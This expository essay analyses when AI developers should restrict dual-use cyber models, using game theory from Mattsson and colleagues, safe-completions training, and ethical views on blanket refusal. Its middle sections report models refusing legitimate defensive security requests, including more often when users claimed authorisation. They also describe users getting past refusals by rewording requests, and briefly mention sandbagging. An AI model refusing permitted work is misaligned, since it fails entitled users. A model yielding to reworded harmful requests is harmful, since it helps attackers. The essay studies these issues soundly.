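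In that version, the defender divides resources of different strengths between a left and a right target. The attacker has half the defender's total strength and sends all of it to one target. The stronger side wins, a coin toss settles ties on the left, and the defender wins ties on the right. The attacker's best strategy depends on whether the defender can divide her resources into two groups of equal strength. She can if their strengths are 3, 2 and 1, but not if they are 5, 2 and 1. The attacker should attack the left target two thirds of the time if she can, and half of the time if she can't.

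No known method can always quickly determine whether a long list of large numbers has an equal split. But the defender's best strategy uses an equal split whenever one exists. If the AI publishes that strategy, the attacker can find out whether there is an equal split just by checking whether the strategy uses one.

### Giving up one of the three conditions

Any two of the conditions can hold together, as Proposition 3 shows, if the attacker can't always find his minimax strategy without advice. The three ways of doing this correspond to choices that a developer could make:

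- The AI tells only the defender. She gets full help and the attacker gets none, but the advice is no longer public. A developer that verifies its users is trying to achieve this.
- The AI tells everyone. The defender gets full help and so does the attacker, as with open access.
- The AI tells no one. The attacker gets no help and neither does the defender, as when a developer refuses everyone.

If the attacker could always find his strategy without the AI's help, there would be no limit on what he could compute, so a restriction would achieve nothing. A restriction also achieves nothing in the formula for open access when misusers have an equally good tool and H falls to zero.

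Conitzer's slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, describe the theorem in terms of "a person with good intentions" and "a person with bad intentions". The theorem concerns whether the attacker can find his best strategy, not how much damage he does with it. It is therefore not an argument against releasing dual-use models, though Conitzer's wording makes it easy to mistake for one.

### Does public advice make the defender worse off?

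If both sides receive full advice and follow it, the hospital gets the value of the game, an expected loss of $750,000. Refusing everyone is better only if the hospital would have lost less than that without the advice. That depends on how well each side would have played unaided:

| Play without advice | Hospital's expected loss | Effect of full public advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random | $1 million | Saves $250,000 |
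| Analyst always watches billing, intruder always attacks records | $3 million | Saves $2.25 million |
| Analyst always watches records, intruder always attacks billing | $1 million | Saves $250,000 |
| Analyst always watches records, intruder always attacks records | $0 | Costs $750,000 |

In the last row, the hospital is protected because the intruder plans badly, going for the most valuable target without considering that the analyst will be there. Public advice corrects his mistake, which hurts the hospital more than better advice helps it.

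By the definition of the value, a defender who already plays her maximin strategy gets at least the value whatever the attacker does, so full public advice can't help her and may hurt her. If the attacker already plays his minimax strategy, she gets at most the value without advice, so full public advice can't hurt her and may help her. When both play badly, the advice can help or hurt her.

So the case for refusing everyone is strongest when defenders are already competent and attackers are not. Public advice might hurt a large bank with an experienced security team if the bank mainly faces criminals with basic coding skills, who would have the most to learn. It might help a small hospital facing a state-sponsored group that already knows most of what the model could teach, or criminals who can get equally good advice from an uncensored model. A developer usually has both kinds of defender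 and both kinds of attacker among its applicants. The theorem doesn't show which effect is larger, and Mattsson and colleagues don't try to measure this.

### Facts that help both sides, and facts that help only one

In Theorem 2, the AI helps by doing a calculation. An AI might also help by having information its users lack, such as where a program has a flaw. Mattsson and colleagues study this case in a second model, in which the AI has access to the true state of the world and the players know only how likely each state is.

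In Proposition 5's treasure hunt, a treasure is equally likely to be at either of two locations, and the defender and the attacker each search one. If only one player finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2.

Without advice, each player expects a payoff of 1/2, because the game is the same for both. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always goes to the right place. She gets 1 if the attacker guesses wrong and 1/2 if he guesses right, and each happens half the time, so she expects 3/4. If the AI tells both players, they both go to the right place and she gets 1/2, no more than she expected without advice.

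It doesn't lower it either, so refusing everyone gains nothing here. The defender is hurt because the AI can't advise her alone. If only one of the two players asks for advice and the AI can't tell which, the formula for open access applies. Advice raises the defender's payoff by 1/4 if she receives it and lowers it by 1/4 if the attacker does. B and H are therefore equal, so answering is better than refusing as long as fewer than half of those who ask are attackers.

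Public advice can hurt a defender because it also informs the attacker. If a fact is worth little to the defender but a great deal to the attacker, announcing it leaves the defender worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, discuss the well-known result that additional information can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game, but this result applies to information that only that player receives.

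Proposition 6 uses a game with four states where some facts help only one side. Imagine that each night a hospital has to restore its data from one of two backups, while an intruder tries one of two doors. On any night exactly one thing is wrong, with equal probability: backup 1 is corrupt, backup 2 is corrupt, door 1 is unlocked, or door 2 is unlocked. If a backup is corrupt, the hospital gets 1 for choosing the good one and 0 for choosing the bad one, whatever the intruder does. If a door is unlocked, the hospital gets 0 if the intruder tries that door and 1 if he tries the other, whatever the hospital does. (The backups and doors are invented, but the payoffs are those of Mattsson and colleagues.)

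| What is wrong | No advice | AI reveals everything | AI reveals only backup problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup 1 is corrupt | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup 2 is corrupt | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Door 1 is unlocked | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Door 2 is unlocked | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Hospital's average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If the AI reveals everything, the hospital gains on nights with a bad backup but loses as much on nights with an unlocked door. If the AI reveals only backup problems, and gives the same reply whichever door is unlocked, the hospital's average rises to 3/4. Telling the hospital everything in private would also give it 3/4, because knowing which door is unlocked doesn't help it in this game. So by revealing only backup problems, the AI can help the hospital as much in public as it could in private, without helping the intruder.

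This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, where the players lack computing power and the two best strategies are so closely connected that the attacker can get from one to the other. In the game with four states, the players lack facts instead, and the AI can separate the facts that help the hospital from those that help the intruder.

How much a developer can gain from selective disclosure therefore depends on how many of its model's abilities can help defenders without helping attackers. Advice on making backups helps defenders almost exclusively. But the location of an unrepaired flaw is useful to both engineers and intruders, and finding such flaws is a large part of what makes restricted cyber models valuable.

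Even when the facts that help defenders differ from those that help attackers, the model has to work out which ones to reveal. Mattsson and colleagues cite *Bayesian Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Persistent State, with Application to Security Games* (Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi, 2020) for the result that computing the most a defender can gain from public disclosure is NP-hard, even in a restricted class of security games. This means that no known method solves every case of the problem in a reasonable time. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014) gave a similar result for zero-sum games, under an unproven assumption about computing. One of its games is played on a network where the links at one node are vulnerable and the defender can protect only a limited number of nodes.

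*Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (2015) shows that it is also hard to find policies arbitrarily close to the best one, though it gives a method for finding them in one structured class of security games. These results are about the hardest cases and the best possible policy. A developer only needs a policy better than refusing or revealing everything, which may be much easier to find.

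### Partial answers as a middle course

Mattsson and colleagues also consider having the AI give everyone worse advice. It could offer a strategy that is only approximately right, or add randomness so that anyone who follows the advice naively does badly. They expect competition between developers to discourage this, and compare it to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

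Like any other restriction, partial answers are better than both open access and refusal only if they hurt misusers more than legitimate users. In the example with a million applicants, the benefit and the harm of open access are each about $100 million, so open access and refusal both have a net benefit of about zero. Partial answers would produce a net gain of about $40 million if they kept 90% of the benefit and half of the harm, but a net loss of about $40 million if they kept half of the benefit and 90% of the harm.

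OpenAI uses a method called safe-completions to train its models to give partial answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that the company had previously trained models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Users could get around this by changing their wording. For example, the older model o3 gave full calculations for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request looked like an engineering problem, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

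The new method scores each answer in training from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. The model can still earn a high reward by offering a safe alternative. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, withheld the figures for the firework and offered a checklist of what to ask the manufacturer.

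Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained with safe-completions and the other with an older method. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completions model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the older method's. They found the safe-completions model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models scored about equally on safety in automated grading, and the safe-completions model scored higher on helpfulness.

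These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that developed the method, and the reviewers judged only the text of the answers. An answer can also score well for helpfulness by offering an alternative to what the user requested, so a licensed pyrotechnician who needs the figures still has to get them somewhere else.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for doubt. The researchers wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and tested 20 models on them. When models answered ambiguous requests in general terms, an automated grader judged 58% of the answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. It judged only 19% unsafe when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task.

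A general answer can still describe a mechanism or a weak point, so leaving out the instructions may not make it much less useful to an attacker. Changing the task is closer to what the AI does in the game with four states, where it discusses the backups but not the doors. But the comparison doesn't show that vague answers are more dangerous than direct ones, since models may have given vague answers mainly to the riskier requests.

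Uppaal and colleagues also used synthetic requests, and their grader was least reliable on the ambiguous ones. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points for ambiguous requests, compared with 0.17 for harmless requests and 0.21 for malicious ones. The researchers also reworded ambiguous requests without changing their meaning, and about a quarter of the sets of rewordings drew both safe and unsafe answers from the models. A misuser who gets a safe answer could therefore reword the request and try again.

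#### What honest users lose

Partial answers and refusals also fail people who are clearly defenders. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a system so that it is harder to break into), 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, and none of the requests to analyse logs.

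The study counts a generic answer without usable details as a refusal. A defender under attack may get as little from such an answer as from a refusal, which makes the figures more relevant to partial answers. But the three models all date from 2024, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

Models refused students more often when the students said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team (21.8% against 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. An attacker can make the same claim, so an unsupported claim gives a model little reason to be more helpful. It also gives no reason to be less helpful, unless attackers make such claims more often than defenders do.

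In the example with a million applicants, losing 12.2% of the benefit would cost about $12.2 million. The restriction would have to prevent more than about 12% of the harm to make up for that. Campbell and colleagues can't tell whether it would, because none of the requests they studied came from an attacker.

### How much real use resembles these games

Real attackers usually want something other than the defender's loss. A ransomware gang wants money, so it may skip a well-protected hospital for an easier victim. Such conflicts aren't zero-sum, so more information can hurt the player who receives it. In Propositions 7 and 8, Mattsson and colleagues construct such games, in which a well-informed AI that tries to help the defender makes her worse off.

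The games also pair every defender with an attacker, but most legitimate users of a real model will never face an attacker who is using the same model. Theorem 2 has no base rate of misuse, so a developer can't use it to work out whether 100 misusers in a million applicants is too many. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that an AI would already have some situational awareness if it knew how likely it was to be facing an attacker.

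Each game is also played once, with both players choosing at the same time. In reality, an engineer who repairs a flaw removes that target for good, so who acts first can matter a great deal. Repetition can also weaken private advice. If the treasure stayed in the same place every day, the attacker could find it by following the defender. Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi describe a known result that certain endlessly repeated games in which only one player knows the state are equivalent to a game played once with public disclosure.

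For many defenders, the least realistic assumption is that the attacker can make every request the defender can and understand every answer. A hospital has its own source code, network plans and activity logs. If its engineer gives these to a model and asks for a list of repairs, the answer depends on files that an outside intruder doesn't have, so the intruder won't get the same answer by asking the same question. A model's help is much more like public advice when the software is open source, because anyone can download the code and ask a model to find its flaws.

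## Why can a restriction be right beforehand and look wrong afterwards?

When a model helps both legitimate users and misusers and the developer refuses everyone, nearly all the people it turns away are innocent. The earlier example had a million applicants, 100 of them misusers. Suppose each misuser causes $2 million of losses instead of $1 million, so that the answer no longer depends on a single applicant. With open access, the legitimate users would prevent $99.99 million of losses and the misusers would cause $200 million. Refusing everyone therefore reduces net losses by $100.01 million, but it means refusing 999,900 legitimate users to stop 100 misusers.

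Suppose also that the applicants are small firms, that the legitimate ones would use the model to protect themselves, and that the attacks would hit the same million firms at random. Under open access, each firm's expected loss from attacks is then $200.

| Stage | What people know | How refusing everyone looks |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 1 applicant in 10,000 is a misuser, but nobody knows which, not even the applicants | Each firm expects to avoid $200 of losses and give up $99.99 of protection |
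| Interim | Each firm knows its own type | An average legitimate firm expects to avoid $200 and give up $100, but a firm with more than $200 at stake expects to lose |
| Ex post | Everybody knows the types and the outcomes | 99.99% of refusals hit a legitimate firm and prevented no attack |

At the interim stage, a legitimate firm knows that the developer's reason for refusing doesn't apply to it. But the rule also keeps the model from 100 misusers who might have attacked that firm, so an average legitimate firm would still vote for the rule. A firm that would have prevented $5,000 of losses with the model would vote against it, because the rule leaves that firm $4,800 worse off on balance.

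The ex post figure of 99.99% is the share of refusals that were mistakes when judged individually, but expected security depends on the size of the losses. The 999,900 refusals of legitimate firms cost $100 each and achieved nothing, while the other 100 refusals saved $2 million each. The rule was right, with a net saving of about $100 million, because the developer had no way to make the useful refusals without the others.

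### Which facts can justify the decision?

Crummett and Swenson (2019), in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, argue that whether a decision is right depends on the information available to the person who makes it. In their example, a doctor has a medicine that will probably save an unconscious patient but has a small chance of causing a fatal allergic reaction. The patient knows whether he is allergic but can't say so. The doctor should give the medicine, and if the patient dies, the decision was still right given what the doctor knew. The consultant who wants to search a hospital's software is like the patient, because she knows she is honest but the developer can't use that knowledge.

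A developer can justify an access rule only by what it knew, or could reasonably have found out, when it made the rule. That means its estimates of the base rate, the benefits and the harms, the other tools available to both sides, and how hard it would have been to find out more. Whether one applicant was honest, or a gang got into her hospital in December, only helps to assess the result.

Results can still show that the developer's estimates were wrong. If it predicted 100 misusers per million people, it already expected 99.99% of the people it refused to be innocent, so finding this out doesn't show an error. Its estimates would be wrong if, unexpectedly, the misusers had switched to another equally good model, or if the refused firms had lost $500 each instead of the $100 it had estimated. Either discovery should change next year's rule, but it is a reason to fault last year's decision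 only if the developer could have known at the time.

### Hindsight and what people can see

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome has happened, that it was easier to foresee than it really was. After a gang uses a model to break into a hospital, releasing the model looks reckless. After a quiet year, restricting it looks like an overreaction. Access decisions are especially prone to this because some of the outcomes are much easier to see than others:

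| | Legitimate user | Misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses | Visible: she can complain, and point to a break-in she might have prevented | Mostly invisible: the attack never happens |
| Developer allows access | Mostly invisible: she repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it | Visible: the attack has victims, and investigators may trace it to the model |

Whatever the developer does, its mistakes are easier to see than its successes. If it restricts the model, it will hear mainly from innocent people. A journalist who interviewed 1,000 of the million firms, chosen at random, would have a 90% chance of meeting no misusers, and any misuser she met would claim to be innocent. She could easily conclude that the restriction had stopped no misusers.

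Harm from serving a misuser is easier to connect to the developer than harm from refusing a defender. If a misuser attacks someone with a hosted model, the developer may still have records of the requests. But nobody can be sure that the model would have found the flaw in time to prevent a break-in at a company that was refused help. A developer that mainly wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to restrict the model more than is best for expected security, even if refused users complain.

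Developers can reduce the problem by writing down their estimates before they decide, and what they would expect to see if those estimates were wrong. A year without incidents looks the same whether the restriction stopped 100 misusers or there were none to stop. Without a prediction to compare with that outcome, neither a developer who calls the restriction a success nor a critic who calls it pointless can show that the other is mistaken.

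### Would everyone accept the rule in advance?

We can judge a rule fairly by asking whether people would accept it before knowing how it will affect them. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi proposed imagining a chooser who has an equal chance of being any of the people affected. This chooser would pick the option with the highest average welfare, which also has the highest total. In the example with a million firms, she would accept the refusal because she gives up $99.99 of protection to avoid $200 of attacks.

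This leaves out what she would gain if she turned out to be a misuser. If misusers keep half of what their victims lose, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making $1 million, which is worth $100 to her. If we count that, the restriction benefits her by only one cent. Expected security leaves out criminal profits, and most people would agree that nobody can reasonably object to losing a chance to rob others. But then "everyone would accept it" means that everyone would accept it if they ignored what they might gain from crime.

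Agreement also depends on who suffers the attacks. Suppose they hit ten million people at random, of whom only one million applied for the model. Refusing every applicant then saves each of the ten million an expected $20 and costs each applicant $99.99. Harsanyi's chooser has a 1 in 10 chance of being an applicant, so she expects to lose about $10 and save $20, and she still accepts the restriction. The applicants would reject it because, even before learning their types, they expect to lose about $80 each for the benefit of nine million others.

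### Ex ante and ex post contractualism

Harsanyi's method lets many small gains outweigh the applicants' losses. Contractualists object to adding up gains and losses across people in this way. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is right only if one can justify it to each person affected, so contractualists compare the strongest complaint any individual has against each option. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, says a contractualist would save one woman from a terminal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

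When outcomes are uncertain, contractualists disagree about what a person can complain of. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects, so a small risk of death gives someone only a small complaint. Frick (2015) defends this view in *Contractualism and social risk*. Ex post contractualists consider what happens to people, so if somebody will almost certainly die, that person's complaint counts in full even though nobody knows yet who it will be.

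Frick's main example, as Rüger presents it, involves a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and the first has a value of 8. An ex ante contractualist chooses the second vaccine, because a guardian who cared only about one child would choose it, whichever child that was. An ex post contractualist chooses the first, because about 1,000 children will die if they are given the second. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

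Both views can be applied to blanket refusals. The table assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone:

| How the losses fall | Harsanyi | Ex ante contractualism | Ex post contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each refused firm loses $100, and each attack costs one of the million firms $2 million | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same, but the attacks hit ten million people, most of whom never applied | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
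| One refused firm in 10,000 loses $1 million and the rest lose nothing, while each attack costs 200 of the million firms $10,000 each | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

The total losses are the same in all three rows. In the second row, an ex ante contractualist allows access because an applicant's complaint against refusal (about $80) is stronger than anyone else's complaint against access ($20). In the third row, an ex post contractualist allows access because a refused firm may lose $1 million while no victim of an attack loses more than about $10,000. A developer that reports only total losses leaves out who bears the losses and how concentrated they are, which many people would consider essential.

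#### When the victims exist but nobody can name them

Rüger objects to Frick's view with a case in which the victims' fate is already fixed. A vaccine cannot work for 1,000 children with a particular gene. Doctors tested all the children, but lost the results before they could identify anyone. Every child now appears to have a 0.1% chance of dying, so on Frick's view the vaccine is acceptable. If the doctors recovered the results, the vaccine would become unacceptable, because the 1,000 children would be known to have no chance of surviving. Rüger thinks losing the results can't make this much difference.

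In his other example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes and makes a bystander choose where he shoots. If he fires at the one box of ordinary glass, he kills the person inside. If he fires at the other 25, which have thicker glass, flying debris disfigures those hostages and reduces their well-being from 10 to 9.5. A contractualist who can see into the boxes would save the one. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 when the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 when he fires at the others. An ex ante contractualist would have to let one person die to spare 25 people a lesser injury, which is the kind of trade contractualists wanted to rule out.

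Refused users resemble these hostages because each is already either a legitimate user or a misuser when the developer decides. If Rüger is right, the developer can't reduce the complaint of a firm with $1 million at stake by averaging it with the complaints of firms that have nothing at stake. The developer has to compare that firm's whole loss with the whole loss of an attack's worst-hit victim. This comparison may still favour refusal, for example if the victim loses $2 million.

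*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a compromise called objective ex ante contractualism, which discounts complaints only for objective risk, not for the decision-maker's ignorance. On this view, a firm whose software already contains a flaw that only the model would find would presumably have a strong complaint, even if nobody had noticed the flaw. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen wants to count both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they live under.

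*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) argues that contractualists face a dilemma over ordinary policy. On the ex post view, people can object on the basis of actual outcomes, which makes most public policies hard to justify because nearly all of them harm somebody. On the ex ante view, only expected outcomes count, and contractualism begins to look like cost-benefit analysis. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, goes further and argues that contractualist principles either are aggregation under another name or would forbid all action when applied to everyday risks. A ban on all action would prevent a developer from refusing access as well as granting it.

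### Deciding as one would with full information

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) criticise the ex ante Pareto principle, which underlies the ex ante view. Under this principle, we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than any other option.

In their main case, two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them both with the same one of two medicines. The first leaves each boy with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8). The second leaves one boy with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each boy is equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine gives each boy an expected utility of 0.825, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it.

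Teresa also cares about whoever ends up worst off. If she knew Adam would be the lucky one, she would choose the first medicine for Bill's sake, and if she knew Bill would be, she would choose it for Adam's. Since she would choose it either way, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. Their Principle of Full Information is that someone who knows she would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world should already rank them that way.

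The principle compares only the options the developer has. A fully informed developer would refuse only the misusers, but this developer cannot identify them, so that option doesn't count against refusing everyone. If exactly 100 of the million applicants are misusers, refusing everyone reduces net losses by $100.01 million whichever 100 they are. Learning their names would not change the fact that refusing everyone leads to lower losses than allowing everyone, so the principle supports refusal when total losses are compared.

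The developer can't apply the principle when it is unsure how many misusers there are. Open access is better if there are 25 and refusal is better if there are 200, so the developer can't know which it would choose with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept a similar limit in a version of their case that affects only Adam. Their argument against relying on people's prospects therefore works when the developer is unsure who will be harmed, but much less often when it is unsure how much harm there will be.

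Concern for the worst off can count against a restriction that leads to very unequal outcomes. Suppose two hospitals are scored on a scale where 1 means unharmed. Open access leads to a limited break-in at each, leaving both at 0.8. Refusing everyone leaves one hospital at 1 and the other badly damaged at 0.65. If each hospital is equally likely to be the damaged one, both would vote for refusal beforehand, because its average outcome is higher, at 0.825. Someone who gives enough weight to the worst off would still allow access, because no hospital would then fall below 0.8. If open access led to the unequal outcome instead, the same reasoning would favour refusal.

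Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for the view that an equal chance makes an unequal result less unfair. Someone who holds this view may prefer the second medicine, because the boy who loses at least had a fair chance. But hospitals rarely have equal chances of avoiding harm from a refusal. If the hospital with the smallest security team always suffers most, the developer can't say that an equal chance made the result less unfair.

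Ignorance doesn't always excuse a choice, however. If Teresa could easily find out how a medicine would affect each boy, she should. If she didn't, she couldn't defend her choice as right given what she knew. The same applies to a developer that could easily learn which applicants are dangerous but refuses everyone without trying.

### Restricting people because of what others might do

On all of these views, the developer may refuse an innocent applicant because some others are dangerous. The philosopher Lester Hunt objects that restricting everyone's access to guns penalises responsible people for what others do. The comparison is useful because guns, like dual-use models, are useful to both attackers and defenders, and a seller often can't tell which one is buying.

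In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, Huemer (2003) argues that people have a right to own firearms unless there are strong enough reasons against it, and that a ban would be justified only if the harms of private ownership were at least several times the benefits. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* (Huemer, 2019), he illustrates the right with a case in which a killer breaks into a house and an accomplice runs off with the victim's gun just as she is about to defend herself. Huemer thinks the accomplice acts almost as badly as if he had killed her himself, and that a government does the same when it disarms people who would have defended themselves.

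A requirement like this would raise the threshold for refusing everyone. In the example with a million firms, refusal reduces net losses when there are more than about 50 misusers per million. If the harm it prevents had to be ten times the benefit it gives up, the threshold would be about 500 per million, and 100 misusers would not be enough. (The figure of ten is an illustration, as Huemer doesn't give an exact multiple.)

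#### The reply from ignorance

The philosophers Nicholas Dixon and Jeff McMahan replied to Huemer that an effective gun ban makes each person safer, so it respects the right to security, which is the basis of the right to own a gun. Huemer responded that a ban doesn't make everyone safer. For example, a woman whose violent ex-husband is much stronger than her is at his mercy if neither can buy a gun. Crummett and Swenson agree about the woman, but think a ban can still be justified if it increases each person's expected safety given what the government knows.

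Crummett and Swenson rely on a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Six trolleys are running down six tracks, each with a footbridge over it. Six people are locked in suitcases, five on the tracks and one on a footbridge, and nobody can tell who is where. Pushing a suitcase off a bridge stops the trolley below. For any one track, pushing gives the person there a 5/6 chance of survival, and doing nothing gives them 1/6. One should therefore push on each track, even though pushing on all six is certain to kill one person and save five. Crummett and Swenson add that this remains true if the people know where they are but can't tell anyone.

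Huemer calls this kind of argument the Ignorance Defense and gives a counterexample. A sheriff can prevent a riot by fabricating evidence against the owner of a car with a certain number plate, without knowing who the owner is. Each villager is more likely to be hurt in the riot than to own the car, so framing the owner increases everybody's expected safety. Huemer thinks this is still plainly wrong, and that it couldn't become wrong just because the sheriff learned the owner's name or saw a blurry photograph. The ex ante Pareto principle has a similar difficulty, and *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is not completely defined. The consultant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a misuser if we describe her as an applicant, and no chance if we describe her as the honest person with a hospital contract.

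But the sheriff's plan works only if an innocent person goes to prison. Crummett and Swenson point out that gun control doesn't normally work by harming the people it disarms. Refusals don't work that way either, since the developer gains nothing when the consultant misses a flaw and would give her access if it could tell she was a legitimate user. This is a good reason to treat refusing her differently from the sheriff's plan, but her loss might still count for more than anyone else's.

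Refusals also differ from Hare's case because a firm is made safer when others are refused the model, not when it is refused itself. Crummett and Swenson answer the equivalent objection about guns with an example in which Abby and Bob are each under attack and about to receive the wrong weapon. Each has a 25% chance of survival. Swapping the weapons would raise both chances to 75%, while giving both weapons to one person would raise that person's chance to 90% and lower the other's to 5%. Abby would be safest with both, but she can't fairly demand them. Similarly, a firm would be safest if it alone had the model, but it can't expect other firms to accept that.

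Crummett and Swenson also consider gun owners who don't consent. Owners who mistakenly reject a policy that would make them safer shouldn't be able to veto it, because a veto would endanger others. Owners who know the policy will make them less safe can reasonably reject it. Crummett and Swenson still think the government should go ahead if it can't identify these owners, many of whom will find that hard to accept.

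#### How far the comparison reaches

Huemer's argument is about a government that forcibly stops people from getting guns, often from willing sellers. A developer that declines to offer its own model takes nothing from the consultant, just as a shopkeeper who decides not to sell guns doesn't violate would-be buyers' rights. The argument applies more directly when a government forbids developers to serve certain users, or when a developer withdraws a model that defenders have come to depend on. A developer may still have some duty to help if nobody else offers a comparable tool, but a duty to help is usually easier to outweigh than a duty not to interfere.

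Open access also relies on statistics about other people. A developer that releases a model because 99.99% of users are honest exposes every potential victim to the other 0.01%. A hospital attacked by a misuser can object that it never agreed to that risk, just as the consultant can object that she did nothing suspicious.

Refusing everyone also doesn't imply that any particular person is probably a criminal. The consultant gets the same answer as a bank or a university. It would be different if the developer refused her because other people from her country had misused the model.

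The objection is strongest when a refused person could prove that the reason for the rule doesn't apply to her. Crummett and Swenson report that the philosopher David DeGrazia would let people have handguns if they show a special need for self-defence, such as living far from the police, and pass a demanding safety course. Crummett and Swenson support this kind of exemption but warn that a person's word alone is poor evidence, because many people would exaggerate the danger or lie. *Against Gun Bans and Restrictive Licensing* rejects even restrictive discretionary licensing as a first response, whether or not guns do more harm than good. A developer that took this view would have to try milder measures before demanding proof from anyone.

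### Why a fixed rule can do better than the best choice each time

A developer may have reason to keep refusing an applicant even after finding convincing evidence that the applicant is honest. Attackers may change their behaviour if they expect exceptions, and then a developer that makes the best choice in every case can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule. Propositions 7 and 8 of Mattsson and colleagues show how this can happen in two games where the players' interests are only partly opposed.

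In a story that fits Proposition 7, malware has infected one of a hospital's two servers. The analyst doesn't know which. She can wipe one of the servers or leave both alone, and wiping the clean one would destroy good data. At the same time, the intruder chooses whether to do as much damage as he can or steal data quietly. The first number in each cell is the hospital's payoff and the second is the intruder's:

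| | Intruder does damage | Intruder steals quietly |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst wipes the infected server | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Analyst leaves both alone | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Analyst wipes the clean server | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an AI, the analyst leaves both servers alone, because she has an even chance of losing 10 if she guesses. The intruder expects this and steals quietly, since he gets 1 that way and 0 from doing damage. The hospital's payoff is 3.

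If an AI identifies the infected server and reports it only to the analyst, she wipes the server, because that is better for her whatever the intruder does. The intruder expects her to throw him out, so he does damage while he can. The hospital's payoff falls to 2, even though the AI correctly identifies the defender, gives her accurate information and has the goal of helping her. Mattsson and colleagues connect this to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that information can have negative value when other people respond to the fact that someone has it.

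If the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing, and the intruder believed it, the hospital would get a payoff of 3. But once the intruder has decided to steal quietly, telling the analyst would raise her payoff from 3 to 4. An AI that always does what is best for her at the time would tell her. The intruder knows this, so a promise of silence alone wouldn't convince him. Keeping quiet looks like a mistake in any single incident, but the hospital benefits only because the AI keeps quiet every time.

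#### When silence gives something away

In Proposition 8, the AI can speak only in public, and it can prove what it says. A hospital's defences are equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI knows which. The intruder chooses how to attack after hearing what the AI has to say:

| | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hospital | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak hospital | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

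Without the AI, the intruder can't tell the two apart. He expects 1/2 from a major attack, 3/2 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack. He chooses the minor attack, and the hospital gets 2.

The AI can raise a strong hospital's payoff from 2 to 3 by revealing that the hospital is strong, because the intruder then leaves it alone. But the intruder soon works out that the AI always does this, so when the AI reveals nothing, he concludes that the hospital is weak. He then launches a major attack, which leaves the weak hospital with a payoff of −10. The average of 3 and −10 is −3.5, compared with 2 without the AI. A commitment never to reveal anything would bring the average back to 2.

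Something similar could happen if a developer used a restricted model to test hospitals' security and published the names of those that passed. Each announcement would help the hospital it named, but together the announcements would show attackers which hospitals had not been named, and so which ones to try. The developer might protect hospitals better by publishing no results, although any strong hospital could fairly complain that publishing its own result would have made it safer.

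If a developer makes exceptions for anyone who describes a convincing emergency, misusers will learn to invent emergencies. A strict rule will sometimes turn away a hospital that really is under attack, but it may still prevent more harm than judging each request individually. That depends on how well the developer can check the claims and how many defenders the rule turns away.

The two propositions show only that commitment can help, and small changes to the payoffs can reverse the result. If the intruder in the first game got 2 instead of 0 from stealing quietly while the analyst wiped the infected server, he would steal quietly whatever she did, and the AI's advice would raise the hospital's payoff from 3 to 4. A developer that defends a strict rule by appealing to commitment should therefore be able to explain how attackers would respond to a looser rule.

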